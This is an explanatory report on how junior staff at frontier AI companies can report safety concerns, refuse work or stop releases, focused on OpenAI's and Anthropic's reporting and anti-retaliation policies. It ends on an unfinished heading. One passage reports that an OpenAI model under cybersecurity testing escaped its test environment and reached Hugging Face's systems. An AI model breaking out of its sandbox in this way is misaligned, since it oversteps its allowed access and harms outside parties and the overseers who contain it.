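# Can junior staff at AI companies report safety concerns or stop a release?

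## What it means to report a concern, refuse work or stop a release

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before a model is released, employees test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Sometimes one of them concludes that a model, or a decision about it, is unsafe. What that employee can do next depends on company policy, the law and how managers behave in practice. The question has been pressing since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

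Junior staff have the least formal power. They may be well paid and expert, but they don't manage anyone or belong to any group that decides on training or release. Contractors, who do some of the same testing, are not employees, and many protections don't cover them.

### How a release decision travels

Outsiders get much of what they know about release decisions from safety frameworks, the rules a developer publishes for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Twelve companies have published one since a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Usually, staff run tests, a safety team writes up the results, an internal committee gives advice, and executives decide whether to release the model. A board may oversee the executives.

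OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a fairly detailed example, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI has set a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the scores roughly reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They compile the scores, with any caveats, into a Capabilities Report.

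The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which might involve outside experts or laboratory work. If the model has reached High, staff then write a Safeguards Report describing how the model could cause severe harm once released, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions.

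All of this is advice, and the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision.

That text dates from April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is also now less clear who writes up the results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The general process has stayed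 the same so far. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model needs a safety review to pass each stage between research and public release. The SAG may review those decisions, and the SSC oversees them.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a junior engineer can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The engineer can also raise a concern, but no step in the release process requires the engineer's consent.

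### Reporting, refusing, stopping and blocking

A reporting right lets someone raise a concern through a set channel and gives someone else a duty to receive it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee may report a suspected violation, and the company commits to tracking and investigating it. A report doesn't stop the work, though, and the person who made it may have to keep doing that work. Staff at Google DeepMind ran into this limit after objecting to Google's military contracts. In May 2026, workers seeking a union there asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune (2026) reported. On 1 December, this was still only a demand. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers hoped to write it into a collective agreement for the London office's 1,200 employees.

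A refusal right protects someone who declines to do a piece of work, but the work may still go ahead without them. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft accepted that some employees might not want to work on certain projects and was willing to let them move to others where possible. It still kept its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Changing teams freed an engineer from working on the contract but gave them no more influence over it. The offer was also weak as a refusal right, because it depended on another post being free.

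A stop right is the power to halt work until someone with authority has looked at the concern. A veto is the power to block a decision for as long as the objection stands. When the SAG asks for more tests, a launch may well wait for the results. But under OpenAI's framework, leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster", so the pause lasts only as long as the CEO is willing to wait. If a committee of company leaders has no veto, a junior engineer doesn't have one either. The board comes closest to having a veto, because it can reverse a decision.

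Everyday talk about "speaking up" can blur these differences. A company that invites every employee to raise concerns has promised them a right to report, but not a right to refuse work or stop a release.

### Why grade matters

An engineer who runs an evaluation knows things that a summary can leave out, such as that a run crashed halfway or that the model did something odd that no score captured. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees see AI's risks first. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers in the AI industry, says in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that regulators would struggle to detect the same risks because the technology changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it. It also cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud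 and internal audits 16.5%. Fraud is easier to recognise than a dangerous model, so these figures apply only loosely to AI.

One engineer may see only one test, while the SAG has both reports and some idea of what other developers' models can already do. A result that looks alarming on its own may look less so alongside that information. This is a fair reason not to give every engineer a veto, but it is a poor reason to ignore an engineer who reports a concern, and it does not justify punishing them.

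The main thing junior staff lack is independence. Their managers influence their pay and next assignment, and can also cut off their access to evidence. For its more capable models, OpenAI limits access to systems and data according to a person's job and need to know, so an engineer who is transferred can lose access to the model in dispute. Equity adds to the pressure. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity to stay free to warn the public. Employees whose visas depend on their employer may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

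Seniority helps staff who raise concerns, but it doesn't guarantee their protection. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said it was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is hard to prove in such a case, and that coworkers may conclude that speaking up is risky. A junior employee would find retaliation just as hard to prove, and would have less money and a smaller reputation. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which AI employees expressed fear of retaliation. Fear alone can keep people quiet, though the surveys don't measure how often companies retaliate.

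### When a danger breaks no law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain things, which for most private-sector workers in the United States means breaches of some law. In California, where much of the industry is based, the general statute protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, according to the legal research group LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It does not protect someone who reports a grave danger that breaks no law, nor does it cover contractors, although AI companies often rely on them for safety testing. General laws in other states also tend to cover only reports of suspected violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, and Congress has never passed a whistleblower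 law that covers all workers.

Protecting people who report illegal activity works tolerably well where lawmakers already know the dangers. For example, a factory that tips solvent into a river breaks a rule that exists because earlier factories did the same. There are still few rules for AI. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in June 2024, in an open letter calling for a "right to warn". In a passage that LawAI quotes, they wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated".

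In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Once the breach had happened, a lawyer could at least try to match it to a statute. An earlier warning could have prevented the harm, but it would have rested only on an engineer's forecast.

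Employees may also report dangers that develop more slowly. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes an example in which an employee discloses that a model encourages emotional attachment in users and contributes to psychotic episodes. Even California's newer AI law, SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, would probably not cover that disclosure.

Lawmakers have sometimes drafted the protection differently. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and rail workers who in good faith report a hazardous condition. Illinois has a comparable rule. LawAI points out that protection under all three depends on how serious and how likely the danger is. This partly answers the common worry that such laws would treat any vague unease or disagreement with the boss as whistleblowing.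 Somebody still has to judge whether a danger is substantial and specific, and with a new kind of model this may be hard even for people who know it well.

Company rules can have the same gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuasion from the framework to its other policies. A model could therefore do a lot of damage without anyone violating the framework.

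### One engineer, two situations

Take an evaluations engineer who has been in the job for two years and manages nobody.

In version A, the company has stated in a published safety document that it completed a certain test, but the engineer knows that the team cut the test short. Companies now routinely make public statements of this sort. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the company evaluates models before deployment, documents the results in a report and publishes details at launch. The engineer can report a fact that someone else can check against the logs. The company may also have broken the law, since California prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

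In version B, everyone has followed the rules. The tests ran to the end, the reports are accurate, the committee recommended release and the CEO accepted the remaining risk, but the engineer still thinks the model is too dangerous to release. This could easily happen, because whether safeguards reduce a risk enough is a matter of judgement. For example, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably capable model without them. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An engineer could think the result reckless even if OpenAI met all these conditions.

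Version A is easier to report, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous, because the missing hours of testing might have found no problems. In version B, the engineer has no false statement or broken rule to point to, and is contesting a judgement that company policy assigns to the CEO. The engineer may be right about a far more serious danger, or may be wrong.

How much a policy or law helps this engineer depends on who may use the right it gives, what it covers, who must answer, and what happens if the company punishes the person who used it. The reporting clause in the Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a concern but doesn't mention contractors. It covers possible violations of the framework and concerns about its implementation. This clearly includes version A, but includes version B only on a generous reading. OpenAI commits to investigate reports and to take corrective action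 when it finds them substantiated, but the clause sets no deadline and doesn't identify, by name or title, anyone who must reply. It also doesn't address punishment for reporting, which is covered in a separate document, OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy.

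## OpenAI's reporting policy, from the 2024 exit agreements to the 2026 revision

People who work for OpenAI report wrongdoing and safety concerns under its Raising Concerns Policy. The company first published it in October 2024, five months after reporters learned the terms of the exit agreements it had been asking employees to sign.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. They could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. People at start-ups often accept lower salaries in exchange for equity, so their equity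 could be most of what they owned. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the CEO, to put more time and money into guarding against AI's risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. In a New York Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald, he valued the equity at stake at roughly $1.7 million. Other estimates went up to $2 million. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its internal information.

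Kokotajlo described his choice in an online comment on 11 May, and Vox published its investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. On 23 May OpenAI sent the same assurance to former employees, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). A provision is mutual if the company also promises not to disparage the employee.

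Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. It also reported that senior leaders had approved the terms. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every provision.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such exit agreements, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. These numbers don't show how many stayed silent because of the agreement. OpenAI backed down under pressure from the press, without an order from a court or regulator. The law that let it propose such terms did not change, so another developer could still propose them.

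### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter of 4 June 2024 that called for a "right to warn". Eleven of its 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said this was because they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

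The signers, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested equity;
- to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
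- to support open criticism, and let employees take concerns to any of those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, its employees should try that first. One of them, William Saunders, later explained why the difference between trade secrets and confidential information matters. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* describes trade secrets as details that could help another organisation copy a system, and confidential information as anything the company hasn't made public, including internal discussions and safety information that wouldn't help a competitor.

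An OpenAI spokesperson replied that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The company had opened this hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024.

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator for securities markets, whose rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting violations to it. A letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce those rules against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleged that OpenAI's agreements banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC and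 required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. According to the firm, employees also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present employees about their rights. They also asked for an order to correct what they called a culture of secrecy. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action, according to AIWI. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) followed up in an August letter to Altman, asking how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since the start of 2023 and whether OpenAI had allowed them to. If employees had to ask first, the company would know who wanted to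 talk to the government and could refuse permission.

### Two kinds of concern, two procedures

That October, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy that distinguished reports of misconduct from "concerns about business or policy decisions". OpenAI promised to investigate reports of misconduct. An employee's concern that a launch was reckless counted as a concern about a business decision, so OpenAI would pass it to the team responsible for the subject, which could easily be the team that had planned the launch. The policy set no deadlines for handling either kind of concern.

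OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, agents, the "extended workforce" employed by other firms, and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It therefore covers contractors, whom California's general whistleblower statute does not cover. In most cases, OpenAI asks outside workers to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The policy mentions former employees only in its European Union appendix, as one of the groups that EU law protects.

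The policy still has two categories, now called "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns". OpenAI handles them differently:

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law, regulation or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI policies; dangers in the workplace | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
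| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Preferably normal discussion at work, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No stated time |
| Who examines it | An investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people making the decision, with enough information? |
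| News for the person who reported | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and notice when OpenAI has resolved the issue | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Who may hear of it | HR and the appropriate manager; in serious cases the board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC, if Compliance and the experts think it appropriate |

The Misconduct procedure is the stronger of the two, but it has weaknesses. An update is due within 30 days, but the investigation may take longer. At the end, the investigator reports to the "appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but doesn't explain how it would handle a complaint about someone at the top of the company.

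OpenAI says its review of an AI Safety Concern is not a formal investigation. The review can end if Compliance and the experts conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved. They may also refer the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's SSC. The person who raised it has no right to insist on any of these outcomes.

It isn't always clear which procedure applies. OpenAI's examples of AI Safety Concerns include "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", while intentional violations of its AI safety policies count as Misconduct. A skipped test could therefore fall into either category, depending on whether someone meant to break the rule. An engineer can often see that a test didn't happen without knowing why. OpenAI encourages people who are unsure whether something is Misconduct to report it anyway.

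### The Integrity Line

Anyone nervous about going to a manager can use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing at any hour. Compliance runs the line and can ask follow-up questions or suggest a meeting through it without learning who the person is. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that could identify someone. The 2024 policy also included a sentence prohibiting staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, which the 2026 version omits.

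Even if the technology hides an employee's name, details that only one person could know can still identify them. If two engineers ran an evaluation and one reports that it crashed halfway, their manager could guess who reported it without metadata. An engineer in a small team has to choose between a vague report and one that could identify them, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report of Misconduct that is too vague.

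When someone reports a concern under their own name, OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need to know it. Outside the EU, it doesn't promise to ask for consent before telling those people who made the report.

### Protection for people who report or refuse

OpenAI's policy protects people who raise concerns in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that Misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention. The standard is fairly generous, since an engineer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, or even turn out to be right. Knowingly raising a false or misleading concern is bad faith, which the policy doesn't protect. Neither definition covers someone who is sincere but unreasonable, and an impatient manager might see a junior employee's worry about an unfamiliar risk that way.

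The policy also forbids retaliation against people for "refusing to participate in misconduct". An engineer could use this protection to decline to falsify a test report or delete records that the company has a legal duty to keep. The protection is narrow because it depends on the definition of Misconduct. It would not cover an engineer who refuses to help release a model that has passed every required review, however dangerous the engineer believes the model to be, because that work is lawful and company policy allows it.

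It is also unclear what happens to someone who refuses in good faith but is mistaken. For reporting, OpenAI explicitly accepts a reasonable belief that Misconduct "may have occurred", but the refusal clause has no such wording. A cautious engineer would report before refusing, so that the good-faith protection for the report already applied.

OpenAI defines retaliation to include attempts to dismiss or demote someone, cuts to their responsibilities, harassment, and a pattern of deliberately isolating them. OpenAI may discipline or dismiss people who retaliate. It also treats retaliation as a form of Misconduct, so a complaint about it should get the faster procedure, and Compliance may check on the person 30 to 45 days after the case closes. The policy contains nothing about reinstatement or compensation for someone who has already lost a job.

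The policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Some exception like this is necessary, because otherwise a poor performer could become impossible to dismiss by filing a report. But it will be central to many disputes, since a company that wanted to punish an employee for a report would be unlikely to give that as the reason. A bad review two months after a safety report could be retaliation or honest feedback, and OpenAI doesn't say who would have to prove which it was.

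Dismissal for breaking another rule raises the same difficulty. Under the policy, Misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, mishandling restricted data, and taking company documents outside OpenAI's systems (unless the law protects this). An engineer who copies test logs to back up a concern could therefore be investigated too. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that three safety researchers it had dismissed had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this and call the grounds a pretext.

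### Reporting to outside authorities

Employees may go to an outside authority at any time, without trying internal channels first and without telling OpenAI. The company promises not to retaliate against employees who do so in good faith. This is the reverse of the consent requirement that the whistleblowers described to the SEC in 2024.

OpenAI defines outside authorities broadly, but includes only government bodies. It names the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, and the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise. It also includes Congress and any national, state or local body that enforces laws or is legally authorised to receive reports. The most useful entry for AI safety is the California Attorney General's hotline, because OpenAI says staff can use it to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues"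 as well as breaches of SB 53.

The country appendix lists more recipients for reports. Staff in the EU can go to the national or European authorities designated by law. In Ireland, these include the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank. In the United Arab Emirates, recipients include the labour ministry, the police and the data office. It is less clear whether a government institute that tests AI models but enforces no law qualifies as a recipient.

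Journalists, academics, campaign groups and independent testing organisations are not on the list. In the EU, the law may protect employees who go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might hide or destroy the evidence. The appendix repeats these conditions, but OpenAI offers nothing similar to employees elsewhere. OpenAI announced the revision in *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It said there that its confidentiality agreements still ban current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and gave national security as a reason.

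### Is there a good reason to handle safety separately?

OpenAI has two arguments for the separate procedure. One is that people need a lot of context to assess a safety concern, so it is better discussed where research and launch planning happen. The other is that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and a decision isn't improper just because someone dislikes it.

Both points have some merit. An investigator can establish whether an executive took a bribe by reading bank records, but someone from HR couldn't determine through interviews whether a safeguard is strong enough for a model with some skill in biology. A formal investigation also puts a colleague under suspicion. If every disagreement about a launch led to one, people might become more careful about what they wrote down, and safety discussions would get worse.

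These arguments justify using experts and avoiding the language of guilt, but they don't explain why a safety concern has no deadline or why the person who raised it can't appeal. Compliance could acknowledge a message about a dangerous model in two business days as easily as one about a false expense claim. If OpenAI is worried that the board would receive too many appeals, it could limit their number or require new evidence.

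AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment of the new version, found that it significantly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the review arrived, so the changes can't all be attributed to AIWI.

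AIWI particularly welcomed the larger role for Compliance. In 2024 the Legal team had been central, and a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person who reports. AIWI also approved of the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. AIWI gives OpenAI a little too much credit for the deadlines, which appear only in the Misconduct procedure. Like the old policy, the 2026 policy sets no deadline for handling a concern about a dangerous model if no rule has been broken.

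The group's main criticism is that employees may be unable to enforce the policy. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Unless OpenAI has made its promise legally binding, an employee who suffers retaliation for a report that no statute covers may have no claim. AIWI found no binding wording in the policy and no warning to staff that the promise may be voluntary. OpenAI also hasn't ruled out using attorney-client privilege to withhold records of its investigations, which a dismissed employee might need in court. The Information reported that OpenAI and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

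Independence is another weak point. AIWI couldn't tell from the policy how far Compliance is free from Legal, HR and the executives, or whether the subject-matter experts come from outside the company. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, OpenAI said that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management on its own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI left both powers out of the policy that employees read six months later.

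AIWI also noted that OpenAI publishes no figures on how many reports it receives or how they are resolved. It found gaps between the policy and SB 53, which requires, among other things, monthly updates for people who report under it. AIWI assessed only the written policy, so OpenAI may do more in practice, but employees deciding whether to trust the system will have little other information.

The group advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. It cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If most people report internally first, as seems likely, that share would be high even if internal reporting were no riskier than external reporting. AIWI's legal point is stronger. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major US law on financial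 whistleblowing, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer and not to the SEC.

### How the 2024 requests have fared

OpenAI has come closest to meeting the letter's request about criticism and equity. It had dropped its standard ban on criticism before the letter came out, and in 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that such bans remained only in mutual agreements with particular people. The commitment depends on those statements and the May 2024 message, because the Raising Concerns Policy doesn't mention vested equity or public criticism. An employee who signs a mutual agreement is again barred from criticizing the company.

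OpenAI has only partly met the request for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The Integrity Line is anonymous, but reports go to Compliance, which decides whether to pass a safety concern to the board's committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 policy lists the board as a place to take a concern. Employees can contact regulators themselves, but OpenAI has set up no route to an independent expert organisation. Staff also have to trust what OpenAI says about the metadata, so the anonymity isn't "verifiable" in the sense that the signers probably meant.

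OpenAI has only partly committed to allowing open criticism. In its policy, it says it values and protects internal disagreement, and it lets staff speak to government, but it gives them no comparable freedom to take a concern to the public or to outside researchers. Saunders's distinction matters here because OpenAI's stated aim in its announcement is to protect trade secrets, which the signers had accepted, while its policy treats any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to a third party as Misconduct. That could include an internal email about a rushed test, even though no competitor could use it to build anything.

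OpenAI has not accepted the request to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort. The conditions in EU law are fairly close to what the signers wanted, but they don't help engineers in San Francisco.

### The cut-short test and the risky release

In version A, OpenAI has told the public that it completed a test, but the evaluations engineer knows that the team cut it short. This somewhat resembles an actual dispute. According to Grassley's letter, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, and quoted employees who said the company had "squeezed" the process.

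The engineer would do best to report the false public statement as possible Misconduct, because it may break the law. Describing it only as a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework could put it in the slower procedure. A Misconduct report should bring an acknowledgement in about two business days, an investigator who can compare the statement with the logs, and an update within 30 days. The engineer can also refuse to write the same false claim into another document, and can call the California Attorney General without telling anyone at OpenAI. The engineer would be wise to tell the investigator where the logs are and not to copy them to a personal laptop.

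In version B, everyone has followed the rules and the CEO has accepted the remaining risk, but the engineer thinks the release is reckless. The 2026 policy helps this engineer more than the reporting clause in the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI's list of AI Safety Concerns includes "insufficient mitigations" and "emerging risk from new model capabilities", so the engineer can raise the matter and has a promise of protection from retaliation.

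If the engineer knows of odd behaviour in testing that the SAG never heard about, the decision-makers may have lacked sufficient information, which is what Compliance is supposed to check. If the SAG and the CEO saw the same evidence as the engineer and judged it differently, Compliance can reply that the right people made an informed decision. OpenAI asks staff in that position to consider whether the decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated, and reminds them that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

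The engineer could still warn Congress or the California Attorney General, and OpenAI has promised not to retaliate for that. Refusing to work on the release would be much riskier, since nobody has committed Misconduct. OpenAI doesn't commit to delaying a launch while Compliance reviews a concern, and the review has no deadline, so the model may be public before the engineer gets an answer.

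## Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's public reporting policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework that Anthropic adopted voluntarily. These reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP. Staff report other concerns through other channels, under rules that outsiders mostly can't read. OpenAI's public policies cover more, because it has published both its procedure for reporting misconduct and its procedure for raising safety concerns.

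### From a promise in 2023 to a public policy

Anthropic first promised the channel in September 2023, in version 1.0 of the RSP. That version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to having a policy for reporting non-compliance by the time it reached the third level, ASL-3, and said the policy should allow anonymous feedback.

The reporting channel was running by 2024, but Anthropic kept the policy private. One employee argued online that publishing it would reveal little about whether the company followed it. The employee added that preparing internal documents for release took time and that people might seize on a misreading. A critic replied that a company with a weak channel could describe it in the same terms.

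Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of a possible breach. If their concern was about the officer's own conduct, they could report it to one or more board members. Anthropic also promised to release information about internal reports "periodically".

That November, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic 4.7 out of 10, close to OpenAI's 4.8 and Google's 4.9. Anthropic scored 7 for protection from retaliation, but only 1 for its investigation process and 0 for governance, which includes staff training and outside audits. The graders had to rely largely on what the company told them. Anthropic had no public policy yet but planned to share more soon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

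Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed the decision in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* and noted that neither a regulator nor a scandal had forced it. Anthropic was under some pressure, though, because AIWI had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish such policies and California's SB 53 was about to take effect.

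In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0 and revised the reporting policy to match. It gave staff the revised policy that month and published it on 24 March. Anthropic said it had added reporting channels and a way to ask informal questions about possible violations. The February version of the policy appears to be current, because the company's public log listed no later revision by 26 May and the reporting clause in version 3.4 of the RSP, from 8 July, is the same as in version 3.0.

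### Making a report

An employee who suspects a breach can start by discussing it informally. This suits someone who isn't sure whether a rule applies, but it doesn't trigger an investigation. That requires a report, which the employee can email to the Integrity and Compliance team or submit through an anonymous hotline on an outside platform.

One Anthropic employee tried the hotline in 2024 and described it in an online discussion. The employee had forgotten the name of the internal link and found it by searching a list. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to the outside platform. Anyone could open the platform without a company device, so people could file a report from home or after leaving Anthropic. The platform accepted documents and gave reporters a random password so they could return to read and answer messages.

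The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report, so the account shows that the hotline existed and was fairly easy to reach, but not how Anthropic treats a real report. The employee would have raised a real concern in a company chat channel instead, and was very confident that colleagues would welcome it. A new engineer whose manager is keen to launch might be less confident.

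Reports go to the RSO unless the reporter chooses someone else. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The RSO also approves decisions about developing and deploying models, and both the RSO and the CEO approve the company's risk assessments. So by default, an employee who thinks an assessment is misleading reports it to one of the two people who approved it.

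Under the December 2025 policy, reports about the RSO went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of the CEO, Dario Amodei. In the 2024 discussion, an outsider had already asked for reports to go to a board member other than the two Amodeis. The employee accepted that complaining to one Amodei about the other might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest another route. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has partly fixed the problem by promising staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The RSP has no matching rule for reports about the CEO.

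Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to investigating reports promptly, correcting any breach it substantiates, and documenting its findings. The policy doesn't define "promptly" in days or require the company to delay a release during an investigation.

The board hears about all reports every quarter, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them. This improves on version 2.2, under which the RSO told the board about substantial cases and overall trends, and so had more say over what it heard. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. But the company makes both findings itself. If its investigators wrongly dismiss a report, the board might not hear of it for up to three months, by which time the model could be public.

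### What the channel doesn't cover

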